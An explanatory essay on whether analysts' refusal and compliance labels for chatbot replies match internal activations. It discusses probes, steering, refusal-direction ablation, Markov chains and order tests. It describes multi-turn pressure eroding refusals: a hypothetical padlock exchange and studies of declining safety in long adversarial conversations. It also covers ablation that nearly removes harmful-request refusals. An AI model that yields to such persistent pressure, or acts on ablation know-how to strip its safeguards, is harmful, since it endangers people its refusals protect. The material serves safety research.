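# Do the behavioral states analysts infer from language model conversations match the model's internal representations?

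## What is being compared: labels on a transcript and activations inside a model

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who study the behavior of chat assistants often reduce a long conversation to a sequence of states, such as refusing, then wavering, then complying. These states are easy to count and suit standard statistics. They also encourage analysts to say that the model was in a refusing state and then left it. Whether anything inside the network matches that description is a separate question. It can be studied empirically, because anyone with the model's weights can record the numbers the network computes while it writes.

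In an invented conversation of five turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply, a user asks how to open the padlock on a neighbor's shed, and the model declines. The user says the tools inside are his own, and the model declines again and suggests waiting for the neighbor. The user then says the neighbor is abroad and has agreed, and the model warns about trespass but loosely explains how padlocks work. The user asks which tool to use, and the model names one and explains how to hold it. The user asks about a second lock, and the model answers just as fully. An analyst labels the five turns, in order, as refuse, refuse, waver, comply, comply.

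Those five words are behavioral labels, categories that an analyst assigns from the text of the replies alone. Between the second and third turns, the user's story changed along with the label, but the sequence of labels doesn't record the story. A model with no lasting state could produce the same five replies, because each new message gave it a different text to respond to.

### How replies get their labels

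The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 21 expressions, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "decline" and "do not". They checked 900 automatic labels by hand, for refusal and two other behaviors, and found 6.5 percent of them wrong. The search missed one refusal to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, because the reply classed the request as disallowed content but used none of the listed phrases. Phrase matching can also label a reply as a refusal when it isn't one. This would have happened with the fourth padlock reply if it had included "do not force the shackle".

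The accuracy of phrase matching depends on the material. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested it on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests resemble unsafe ones. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0 percent of replies, while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3 percent. A widely reused phrase list did far worse in *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026), which labeled a training corpus of 4.2 million examples. Only 12.6 percent of the examples the list flagged were labeled noncompliant, and it found only 6.3 percent of the noncompliant examples. Part of the gap arises because *CompOrca* also counts replies stating that a passage does not contain the answer, which the list was never meant to catch. Part may also come from refusals that phrase matching misses. *Refusal Steering* (2025)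 documents Chinese models that handle politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or reciting an official narrative, without apologizing.

A judge model is a second language model that classifies each reply under written instructions. It can handle such cases, but only after someone has decided how to classify them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply that consists of "it's important to note" and no content as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. The third padlock reply could well count as compliance under the second rule, in which case the labels would not record the wavering state.

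Judges agree least on the middle category, partial compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two judge models sort about 35,000 replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. Most of that agreement came from refusals. When at least one judge labeled a reply a refusal, both did in 91 percent of cases. The corresponding figures, computed from the same counts, are 39 percent for partial compliance and 41 percent for full compliance. A judge can also label identical replies differently. One of the models Larsen studied gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge's labels differed for nine of those prompts. Repeated labeling reveals this inconsistency but not errors that the labels share. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), for example, people reviewed 500 replies that a judge had labeled refusals, and a majority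 of the reviewers found a substantive answer in 136 of them.

Researchers usually judge labels against human coding. In Glass and Miron's study, two coders agreed on 96.7 percent of 150 examples. Both used the same codebook, so their agreement shows that people can apply its definition consistently, but not whether the definition is right. In the study by Joad and colleagues, each pair of the three coders agreed on 90 to 95 percent of replies. The replies they disagreed on typically asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help, which is roughly what an analyst of conversations would call wavering.

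Errors of this size distort a sequence of labels more than a count of them. At an error rate of 6.5 percent, a conversation of twenty replies contains 1.3 wrong labels on average, and one wrong label in the middle of a run of identical labels creates two false transitions.

### What a model computes while it writes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the current token and the earlier ones and adds the result to the current token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a reply of 300 tokens produces 9,600 hidden states. The model uses the last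 layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

A label covers a whole reply, so an analyst who wants to compare it with the model's activations has to choose which of those thousands of vectors to use. Simhi and colleagues used the first token of each answer, 85 percent of the way through the model's layers. Joad and colleagues mostly used a position just before the reply begins. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, averaged over the first eight tokens of the reply. The choice matters because a vector from before the reply reflects the conversation so far and whatever the model has computed about its answer, while vectors from the first eight tokens also reflect the reply's opening words. If those words are something like "I'm sorry, but I can't", recognizing a refusal from those vectors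 may be little harder than recognizing it from the text.

The basic tool for reading hidden states is a probe, a simple classifier (usually a weighted sum of the vector's numbers) that a researcher trains on vectors with known labels and tests on others. A related object is a direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which some property appears to vary. To find one for refusal, Joad and colleagues averaged the vectors for prompts that call for refusal, averaged those for harmless prompts, and subtracted. With the difference scaled to length one and written *r*, they could intervene on a hidden state *x* in two ways:

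- steering replaces *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength of the push;
- ablation replaces *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, which removes whatever part of *x* lies along *r*.

An internal state is a region, direction or regime of hidden states that someone proposes as the counterpart of a label. If steering along a direction makes refusals more common, or ablating it makes them rarer, the direction has some influence on behavior.

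### Chains of labels

On the transcript side the basic tool is the Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A transition matrix holds those probabilities. Simhi and colleagues put series of questions from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline, to three open models. Averaged over the models, the matrix was:

| | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not refuse |
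| --- | --- | --- |
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After a reply that did not refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

After a refusal, the next reply is another refusal nine times in ten (top row). After any other reply, the next is a refusal one time in three (bottom row). Each row sums to 1, so if the previous label made no difference, the rows would be identical and the diagonal entries would also sum to 1. Here that sum, the trace, is 1.57. The matrix implies that runs of refusals last ten turns on average and runs of other replies last three, and that about 77 percent of replies in a very long conversation would be refusals. Some of the persistence may come from the questions, because the experimenters placed similar ones next to each other.

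To fit such a matrix, analysts count how often each state follows each other state, then divide each count by its row total. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that users repeatedly told to think again, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the states. The method needs many conversations, since the padlock conversation yields only four transitions and its row for wavering would rest on just one. The method also assumes that earlier labels add nothing once the present one is known, and there is no obvious reason this should hold for a model that rereads its whole context.

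A hidden Markov model lets one state produce different labels and different states produce the same label. The states are unobserved and follow a Markov chain, and each emits labels with certain probabilities. These states are inferred statistically, unlike a neural network's hidden states, which are vectors that a researcher can record exactly. Suppose that the padlock replies come from two unobserved states. A guarded state emits "refuse" 85 percent of the time and "waver" 15 percent, while a yielding state emits "waver" 30 percent of the time and "comply" 70 percent. The guarded state persists from one reply to the next with probability 0.8, and the yielding state with probability 0.9. After the third reply, labeled "waver", the chance that the model is already in the yielding state is one in three. The fourth reply is labeled "comply", which only the yielding state can emit, and this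 raises the estimate for the third turn to 69 percent, although that turn's label is still "waver". The calculation uses no measurements from inside the network, so the two states may not correspond to anything inside it.

### Four things a match can mean

Someone who says that the labels match the model's internals might be making any of four claims, each with its own test.

*Readability* is the claim that a probe can recover the label from the hidden states. It is the easiest claim to satisfy because the hidden states are computed from the text that the labels describe, so ruling out trivial successes takes careful controls. Readability requires only that activations carry information about a property. Criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require the system to use that information for its task.

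*Added prediction* is the claim that hidden states improve forecasts of the next label beyond what past labels allow. To test it, one compares a forecaster built from past labels alone with one built from past labels and hidden states. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides the general method of measuring what a representation contributes beyond a baseline. Readability does not guarantee added prediction. A probe might identify "refuse" perfectly after the second padlock turn and still not help predict the third label, if that label depends entirely on what the user says next or if the vectors hold nothing relevant beyond the current label. He and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer on the next turn, and under the prompt "Think again" the probe's score rose from 0.50 to 0.89 within the first few layers. But 0.50 is only chance level on a balanced sample,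 and a forecaster that used how often the model had already changed its answer would be a stronger baseline.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, made a harder comparison within a single turn. They tried to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final reply would be safe. On one benchmark, a probe on the activations had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 69 out of 100, against 52 for the best monitor that read the text. So activations can hold usable information that readers of the same text miss, though the experiment did not cover prediction from one turn to the next.

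*Control* is the claim that changing the hidden states changes the behavior. Hidden states can predict a behavior well without controlling it. For example, vectors that record the user's persistence might predict a collapse without causing it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this difference within a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the probe down into features, simpler components that a separate network had learned to extract from hidden states. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's output flipped up to 27 percent of its true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

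Control is also possible where readability fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran 12 simple word tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to intermediate layers, could not find the right answer at any layer. A more flexible probe found it in five of the ten. The threshold for success was low, at 10 percent accuracy, but the result is enough to show that the four claims do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before. Negative results from steering also need careful interpretation. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the experimenters first tested their intervention on cases where it plainly should change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion in either direction.

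*Shared structure*, the most demanding claim, is that the internal states have the same boundaries and transitions as the labels. In the padlock case, hidden states sorted without reference to the labels would have to fall into three groups, change group after the second and third turns, and, over many conversations, give about the same transition matrix as the labels. Control does not establish shared structure, because a direction that raises the refusal rate when pushed may vary continuously, with no boundaries between states. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related noncompliance and found many of them far apart, with some pairs nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so anyone judging by steering alone would have concluded that refusal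 was a single thing.

### Two ways a match can fail

In that finding, one label covers several internal states. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the ability, or because the question is missing information, and analysts label all three "refuse". When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals in Gemma-2-9B, refusals of harmful requests on two benchmarks nearly disappeared, while 34 to 45 percent of the refusals over missing information or missing abilities remained. Two refusals in a row therefore need not mean that the model stayed in the same internal state. In the padlock example, the model might refuse first because of the risk of burglary and then because the neighbor has not consented, and the labels would not show that transition.

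In the reverse failure, one internal state produces several labels. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label. Seed and temperature act after the network has computed its probabilities, so the hidden states just before the reply were the same every time, apart from rounding differences. The label then depended on which tokens were drawn, though judge noise accounts for some of the flips. On the two models that both judges labeled, counting only the replies on which the judges agreed lowered the rate from 26.8 to 17.5 percent.

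This second failure depends on where the analyst reads the vectors, because hidden states diverge as soon as the sampled tokens differ. Reading them later does not always prevent it. In Xu's experiment on a model with one billion parameters, the vectors came from the opening of the reply, yet the test set's complying replies, of which there were only 14, were still about as close to known refusals (an average distance of 2.91) as to known compliance (2.98). A detector that compared the two distances ranked complying replies above refusals 96 percent of the time because the refusals were so tightly clustered, so the hidden states supported a good ranking even though they gave a poor boundary.

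## When a chain of labels can describe a model that rereads its whole context

A label that covers several internal states also causes problems in transcript analysis. An analyst who fits a Markov chain to labels assumes that two conversations with the same current label have the same probabilities for what comes next, whatever came before. If both are labeled as refusals but the model is about to comply in only one of them, the assumption is false, and the fitted matrix describes neither conversation. Probability theory has an exact answer to the old question of how much a chain of labels can leave out and still be right.

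### The Markov property and what it does not say

Write *X*₁, *X*₂, … for the states at successive turns. The sequence has the Markov property if, for every turn *n* and every possible past,

P(*X*ₙ₊₁ = *x* | *X*ₙ = *x*ₙ, …, *X*₁ = *x*₁) = P(*X*ₙ₊₁ = *x* | *X*ₙ = *x*ₙ).

Analysts usually also assume that these probabilities stay the same from turn to turn, so that one matrix describes the whole conversation. In a chain of order *k*, the next state depends on the last *k* states, so an ordinary Markov chain has order one.

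Three claims about a sequence of labels are easy to confuse. Independence from history means that even the present label doesn't help predict the next one, which gives a trace of 1. First-order dependence means that the present label helps and earlier ones add nothing. Long memory means that earlier labels still improve the forecast when the present one is known. Independence is a special case of the Markov property, so evidence against independence is not evidence against the Markov property. Simhi and colleagues confuse the two when they write that a chain without carryover "satisfies the Markov property with transition probabilities independent of history". Their trace of 1.57 for refusals rules out independence, but it doesn't show whether a first-order chain is enough.

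A chain of labels that changes slowly can also appear to have a long memory. With two states, the trace of the transition matrix is 1 + λ, where λ is the second eigenvalue, and the starting label's influence is multiplied by λ at each turn. With λ = 0.57, about 6 percent of that influence remains after five turns. If each label persisted with probability 0.99, λ would be 0.98 and about half the influence would remain after 34 turns. That chain would still be first-order, because the first label affects later ones only through the labels in between.

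### What a model carries from one turn to the next

Nearly all chat models are transformers, and a transformer's only memory between turns is its context. Before each reply, the software gives the network the whole conversation. OpenAI accordingly charges for all the previous input tokens even when a developer continues a conversation by citing an earlier response's identifier instead of resending the text. To save time, the software usually caches the vectors computed for earlier tokens, but this adds no information because the earlier text fully determines them. A hidden state at turn *t* is therefore a function of everything up to that point, and the user's opening message can affect it as directly as the latest reply.

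Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) note in *LMRL Gym*, a set of dialogue tasks and text games for training models, that predicting the next token from the last token alone is non-Markovian, but all the previous tokens joined together make a Markovian state. Some ordinary requests also depend on earlier turns. *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "undo the last two changes", which no model can do from the latest image alone.

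Earlier text can greatly affect a model's answers even when nobody refers back to it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions in long dialogues. In the dialogues where the questions never got harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.10 and 0.14 when the models read the dialogue so far, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when they read a verified summary of the current state instead. The difference must come from the earlier text. But we can't tell from it which order of chain would fit the sequence of right and wrong answers, since a first-order chain can also go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

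Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they may not reread it on later turns because providers handle it differently from the rest of the conversation. In the multi-turn example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the system carries over each step's input and output but discards the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to send the reasoning back, however, when the model calls external tools. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a similar policy in 2025, under which the software removed earlier reasoning so the model did not see it on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer Claude models can keep usable reasoning blocks in the context if the developer's code returns them.

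If the software drops the model's reasoning between turns, what the model worked out at turn three is lost at turn four unless the reply reflects it. If the software keeps the reasoning, two conversations with identical visible text can differ in what the model reads. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers never receive the raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model or nothing at all, so an outside analyst can't check for such differences. Researchers who run open models on their own machines can see all of the reasoning.

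### A chain over every possible context

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, turned the point about full histories into a theorem. Take a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window, the longest text it can take in, of *K* tokens. Its possible contexts are all the sequences of one to *K* tokens, and their number is

*T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᴷ.

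If each context counts as a state, a language model generating text is exactly a first-order Markov chain, whatever the network's design. At each step, the model adds one token to the end of the context, and the oldest token drops out if the window is full. The probability of moving to the new context is the probability that the model assigns to the added token, which depends only on the current context.

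A model with two tokens and a context window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, each of which is a state. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on a string of 40 binary digits in which each digit was determined by the parity of the previous three. They then queried the model with every possible context and wrote out the 14-by-14 matrix of transition probabilities. Each context has two successors, so at most 28 of the 196 entries are non-zero. For GPT-3 (2020), they put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³².

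The theorem does not justify a chain with three states, because it relies on each state containing the whole text and a label such as "refuse" keeps almost none of it. Nobody could estimate the full chain by counting transitions either, since a conversation gets longer with every token and cannot return to an earlier context until the window fills.

The theorem also describes a model that writes all the text itself. In a conversation, the user writes part of the text, and Abdulhai and colleagues treat those tokens as coming from the environment. In one of their tasks, a seller has to infer whether a car buyer is impatient. The transition probabilities between labels therefore depend on both the model and its users.

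The theorem's long-run results don't transfer to labels either. Zekri and colleagues proved that the chain over contexts settles into a single equilibrium that does not depend on the prompt, but their bound on how fast this happens is uninformative until the model has written two full windows of text. Even the toy model took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. The 77 percent refusal rate that the SORRY-Bench matrix implies for a very long conversation comes from the fitted table, and the theorem doesn't support it.

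### When merged states still form a chain

Replacing contexts with labels is a case of lumping, which merges many states into one and records only which group the process is in. As *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes, this typically destroys the Markov property. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition under which the property survives, and Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, sets it out in full. Let *p*(*s*, *s*′) be the probability that the underlying chain moves from state *s* to state *s*′. For any two states *r* and *s* that share a label, and for every label *L*,

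Σ *p*(*r*, *s*′) = Σ *p*(*s*, *s*′), where both sums run over all states *s*′ labeled *L*.

All underlying states that share a label must have the same total probability of moving to each label, including their own. Their probabilities of moving to individual states may differ as long as these totals match. The labels form a first-order chain for every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds.

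*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) repeats an example from Kemeny and Snell in which the weather in the Land of Oz is sunny, rainy or snowy. Swapping rain and snow leaves the transition matrix unchanged, so both are equally likely to be followed by sun. An observer who records only "good" weather (sun) and "bad" weather (rain or snow) therefore still sees a Markov chain.

Refusals have no such symmetry. The label "refuse" would satisfy the condition only if every context that ends in a refusal had the same chance of leading to compliance at the next turn. But a model that refuses because it lacks information will probably comply once the user supplies it, while a model that refuses because the request is dangerous may keep refusing.

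The size of the resulting error is easiest to see in a small invented case. Suppose the underlying states are firm refusal (A), weak refusal (B) and compliance (C), with these probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, firm refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, weak refusal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C, compliance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An analyst who sees only the replies labels both A and B "refuse". The condition fails because the chance of moving to "comply" is 0 from A and 0.4 from B.

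In a conversation that starts in A and shows two refusals, the model is in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1 at the second turn. The chance that it complies next is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. In a second conversation, the model complied and then refused once. After complying, the model can only comply again or move to B, the weak refusal state, so it must now be in B, and the chance that it complies next is 0.4. The present label is "refuse" in both conversations, but compliance is ten times as likely in the second.

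A two-state matrix fitted to a very long conversation would hide this. The underlying chain spends a sixth of its time in A, a sixth in B and the rest in C, so half of all refusals are weak. The fitted chance of compliance after a refusal is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is five times the true figure for the first conversation and half the true figure for the second. The estimate also depends on which conversations are used to fit the matrix. If they are short and all begin in A, a larger share of the refusals are firm and the estimate is lower, although the model is the same.

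Lumping also limits the claim of added prediction, that hidden states improve forecasts of the next label. If the Kemeny-Snell condition holds, a first-order chain of labels is exactly right for every starting distribution, and knowing more about the underlying state, such as from activations, cannot improve a forecast based on the present label. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes a measure of how much the uncertainty about the next label falls when one knows the underlying state instead of only its label. In the example, it falls by 0.08 bits per turn, from 0.55.

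A chain of labels can meet the condition without showing how the underlying states behave. Chakraborty constructs a chain with four states in two groups, in which every state has a probability of 0.5 of moving to the other group. The condition holds, and the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin, with a trace of 1 and no carryover. But the underlying process moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4 and never directly back. Even a perfect fit to the labels would therefore leave open the claim of shared structure, that the internal states have the same boundaries and transitions as the labels.

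### Repairing the chain

The obvious fix is to let the next label depend on more of the previous labels, but this adds parameters quickly. A chain of order *k* over *m* labels has *m*ᵏ(*m* − 1) free parameters, so three labels require 6 at order one, 18 at order two and 54 at order three. A hundred conversations of ten replies contain 700 runs of four consecutive labels from which to estimate the 27 rows of a third-order chain's transition table. Most of those runs would fall in a few rows, such as the one for three consecutive refusals, leaving the others with very little data.

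A longer history may still not be enough. In the example, the chance of compliance after an unbroken run of refusals depends on how the run began:

| Refusals in the run | If the conversation began in A | If the run followed a compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The values in the columns get closer but never become equal, so no finite-order chain is exact, even though the underlying process is first-order and has only three states.

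A hidden Markov model suits this case better. With three unobserved states, it would reproduce the example exactly by keeping a running estimate (a belief state) of whether the current refusal is firm or weak. But the analyst has to choose the number of states without seeing any of them, and fitting can give different results from different starting guesses. The standard version also assumes that the unobserved states form a first-order chain and that the user's messages have no effect.

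That last assumption is hard to defend for a conversation. The remaining repair lets the transition probabilities depend on what the user has just written:

P(next label = *j* | present label = *i*, new message of type *u*) = *T*ᵤ(*i*, *j*),

with a separate matrix *T*ᵤ for each type of message. In the padlock conversation, such a chain could attribute the move from refusing to wavering to the claim that the neighbor had agreed.

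Leaving out the user's messages can create apparent carryover where there is none. A hypothetical model that reads only the latest message refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and 10 percent of harmless ones. Users stay with the same kind of request 90 percent of the time. A refused request was probably dangerous, and the next one probably is too, so the probability of another refusal is 0.756. Compliance follows compliance with the same probability, so the trace of the transition matrix is 1.51. This is close to the 1.57 that Simhi and colleagues measured on SORRY-Bench, even though the hypothetical model does not use its earlier replies. If each kind of request had its own matrix, the rows within each matrix would be identical and the carryover would disappear.

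Simhi and colleagues ran such a check on Llama-3.1-8B by holding the question fixed and comparing replies to it after different kinds of preceding reply. The trace, which is the sum of the two probabilities of repeating the previous behavior, was 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer. Before this check, the traces averaged over three models were 1.57 and 1.59. The comparison is rough because the check used one model and far fewer questions, but it suggests that some of the model's persistence is real and that a good part of the measured figure came from the questions. Research on persona drift also found that the latest user message predicts where the model's activations lie.

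Chains driven by messages need a scheme for sorting messages into types, which raises the same difficulties as labeling replies. They also multiply the number of parameters, since five message types and three reply labels give 30. A third problem is that users respond to what the model says. If people rephrase politely after a firm refusal and push harder after a weak one, the message type carries information about the model's earlier state, and some of that state's effect will appear in the fitted matrices as an effect of the message.

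### Testing the order of a chain

The simplest test splits each row of the matrix by the label before the current one. Over a long conversation in the worked example, compliance follows a refusal 15 percent of the time if the reply before that refusal was also a refusal, and 40 percent of the time if it was a compliance. In a first-order chain, the two rates would be the same.

In a similar calculation, Simhi and colleagues took the probability that a behavior recurs after *k* consecutive turns of it and subtracted the probability when the earliest of those turns lacked the behavior. For *k* = 1, this only compares the rows of the matrix. The difference fell sharply at *k* = 2 and 3 but stayed positive, which is evidence that a first-order chain is not an exact description, though it is still usable as a rough one. For refusals in the worked example, the same calculation gives 0.70, 0.25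 and 0.22 for *k* = 1, 2 and 3, so merging two kinds of refusal is enough to produce the pattern.

Pooling conversations that differ in topic or user can also be enough to make the labels appear to have a long memory. Suppose the model refuses each request with probability 0.9 in half of the conversations and 0.1 in the other half, regardless of whether it refused earlier ones. In the pooled data, a refusal follows one refusal 82 percent of the time and two refusals in a row 89 percent of the time.

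Formal tests compare how probable the data are under chains of different orders. They must allow for the extra parameters of a higher-order chain, which make it fit at least as well as a lower-order one. The likelihood-ratio test compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters, which is 12 for order two against order one with three labels. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) instead penalize each parameter, and BIC's penalty grows with the amount of data.

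The choice among these tests matters for short records. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) treats pieces of music as chains and uses BIC alongside the likelihood-ratio test, because the length of the pieces can skew the likelihood-ratio test. Conversations also vary in length. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) reports that BIC finds the right order as data accumulate, while AIC does not always do so, but that BIC performs worse in small samples. In the worked example, where the earlier label has a large effect, a likelihood-ratio test at the usual 5 percent level would need roughly 300 transitions for an even chance of detecting that effect, and BIC would need about twice as many. With a few dozen transitions, a test may favor a first-order chain only because there are too few data to detect the earlier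 label's effect.

Another test, the Chapman-Kolmogorov check, applies to predictions several turns ahead. *Molecular simulations of enzymatic phosphorylation of disordered proteins and their condensates* states that in a Markov chain, the transition matrix estimated directly over *n* steps must equal the one-step matrix raised to the power *n*. In the worked example, squaring the fitted two-label matrix gives a probability of 0.34 that a refusal is followed by compliance two turns later, but the true probability is 0.30. Over four turns, the predicted probability is 0.51 and the true one is 0.40. The labels change more slowly than the chain predicts because firm refusals last longer than the average refusal.

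Biophysicists encounter the same error in practice. In *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading*, a 480-state model of a protein matched the simulated motion well. When the researchers merged the states into seven, the new model predicted faster dynamics than those in the simulation, and they used it for visualization.

The check also yields a timescale. If λ(*n*) is the second eigenvalue of the matrix estimated over *n* turns, then −*n*/ln λ(*n*) estimates how many turns the process takes to lose most of the influence of its starting point. For a first-order chain with two labels, this estimate is the same at every *n*. In the worked example it rises from 2.8 turns at *n* = 1 to 3.3 at *n* = 2 and 4.4 at *n* = 4, while the underlying chain's slowest timescale is 9.5. Biophysicists choose a step long enough for the estimate to level off, which is hard to do in a ten-turn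 conversation.

Passing the check at a few short intervals isn't proof, because a sequence can still fail at a longer one. This happens with the binary digits that Zekri and colleagues used. Each digit is completely determined by the previous three, but if the first three are random, knowing only one of those previous three leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. The digits therefore pass the check until *n* = 4, where they fail because each digit equals the one four places back.

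Comparing average curves is an even weaker test. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had pairs of models debate from opposite positions and fitted chains to whether they agreed at each round. The first-order chain predicted the average rate of agreement with an error of 7.06 percentage points, compared with 6.26 for a second-order chain and 12.22 for a constant. A simple chain can therefore match the average over many conversations, but this comparison does not test whether two pairs that disagree now are equally likely to agree next when one has been deadlocked for a long time and the other has just briefly agreed.

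## Statistical models fitted to transcripts alone

Anyone with transcripts can fit a chain of labels to them, even when the model's weights are private. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 infer states from transcripts alone, some with much more elaborate methods than a single transition matrix. The inferred states include agreement, reliability, style and safety. The studies differ widely in how rigorously they test the fitted model.

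### A chain that follows the average

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposing personas and a choice between two options, such as whether to charge nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. The copies debated for ten rounds, and each ended its replies with its current choice, which the software removed before passing the reply to the other copy. The researchers used three open models and up to 300 scenarios from each of five datasets, and kept only the conversations that began in disagreement. They labeled each round "agree" or "disagree".

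They fitted the chain by counting transitions over all the training conversations. Let *a* be the rate at which agreeing pairs disagree in the next round, and *b* the rate at which disagreeing pairs agree. Because every conversation starts in disagreement, the predicted share of agreeing pairs after *t* rounds is

*p*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ).

This curve differed from the observed rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, only slightly more than a second-order chain did and much less than a constant did. Results for the closed model Gemini-2.5-Pro were similar. Simhi and colleagues suggest from these results that a model's agreement depends mostly on the most recent turn, but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion.

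Whatever process produces the labels, the average at the next round obeys

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)(1 − *a*ₜ) + (1 − *p*(*t*))*b*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the switching rates at round *t*, averaged over all conversations. This is true even of a process with a very long memory. The first-order chain only replaces these rates with constants, so a good fit suggests that the average rates change little from round to round. Individual conversations may still have very different rates. The constant is also an easy rival to beat, because every observed curve starts at zero.

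Suppose that half of the pairs are restless and switch between agreement and disagreement with probability 0.5 at each round, while the other half are stubborn and switch with probability 0.1. All start in disagreement. An analyst who pools ten rounds, including the starting one, estimates the probability of switching from disagreement to agreement, *b*, at 0.27 and the probability of switching back, *a*, at 0.35. The resulting curve differs from the true average by only 2 points, compared with 9 for a constant, but no pair switches at the fitted rates. After four further rounds, the fitted chain gives any pair in disagreement a 27 percent chance of agreeing next. The true chance is 13 percent for a pair that has disagreed throughout and 50 percent for one that has switched in every round.

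The labels in the debate study also don't capture every change of position. If both copies switch sides in the same round, they still agree or still disagree, so the chain records no transition. For Ministral, one of the models, this happened at least once in 48 percent of the scenarios. A chain with four states, one for each combination of choices, would record these switches. The researchers decided against it because options A and B have no consistent meaning across their datasets.

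### Averages over long conversations

The longest conversations come from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They measured how often three open models replied safely when a user persistently pursued one of two harmful requests, with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeling every reply. They count the messages of both sides, so their turns 1, 11 and 101 are the model's first, sixth and fifty-first replies. The percentages of safe replies were:

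| Model | Request | Turn 1 | Turn 11 | Turn 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | first | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | second | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | first | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | second | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | first | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | second | 100 | 52 | 36 |

A two-state chain can reproduce any row of this table. For Gemma and the first request, it would move from safe to unsafe with probability 0.17 at each reply and back with probability 0.03. But the same averages would arise if 15 percent of conversations stayed safe throughout and every other conversation that began safe turned unsafe at some point and stayed that way. If someone monitoring a conversation sees that the twentieth reply is safe, the chance that the fifty-first is also safe is about 15 percent under the chain and about 94 percent under the alternative.

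The full curve is more informative than three points on it. The chain for Gemma would come within about one percentage point of its final level by the twentieth reply, but Salmani and Lewis report that the decline was still continuing near the end of the conversations. A slower process, or probabilities that change over time, would fit that decline better.

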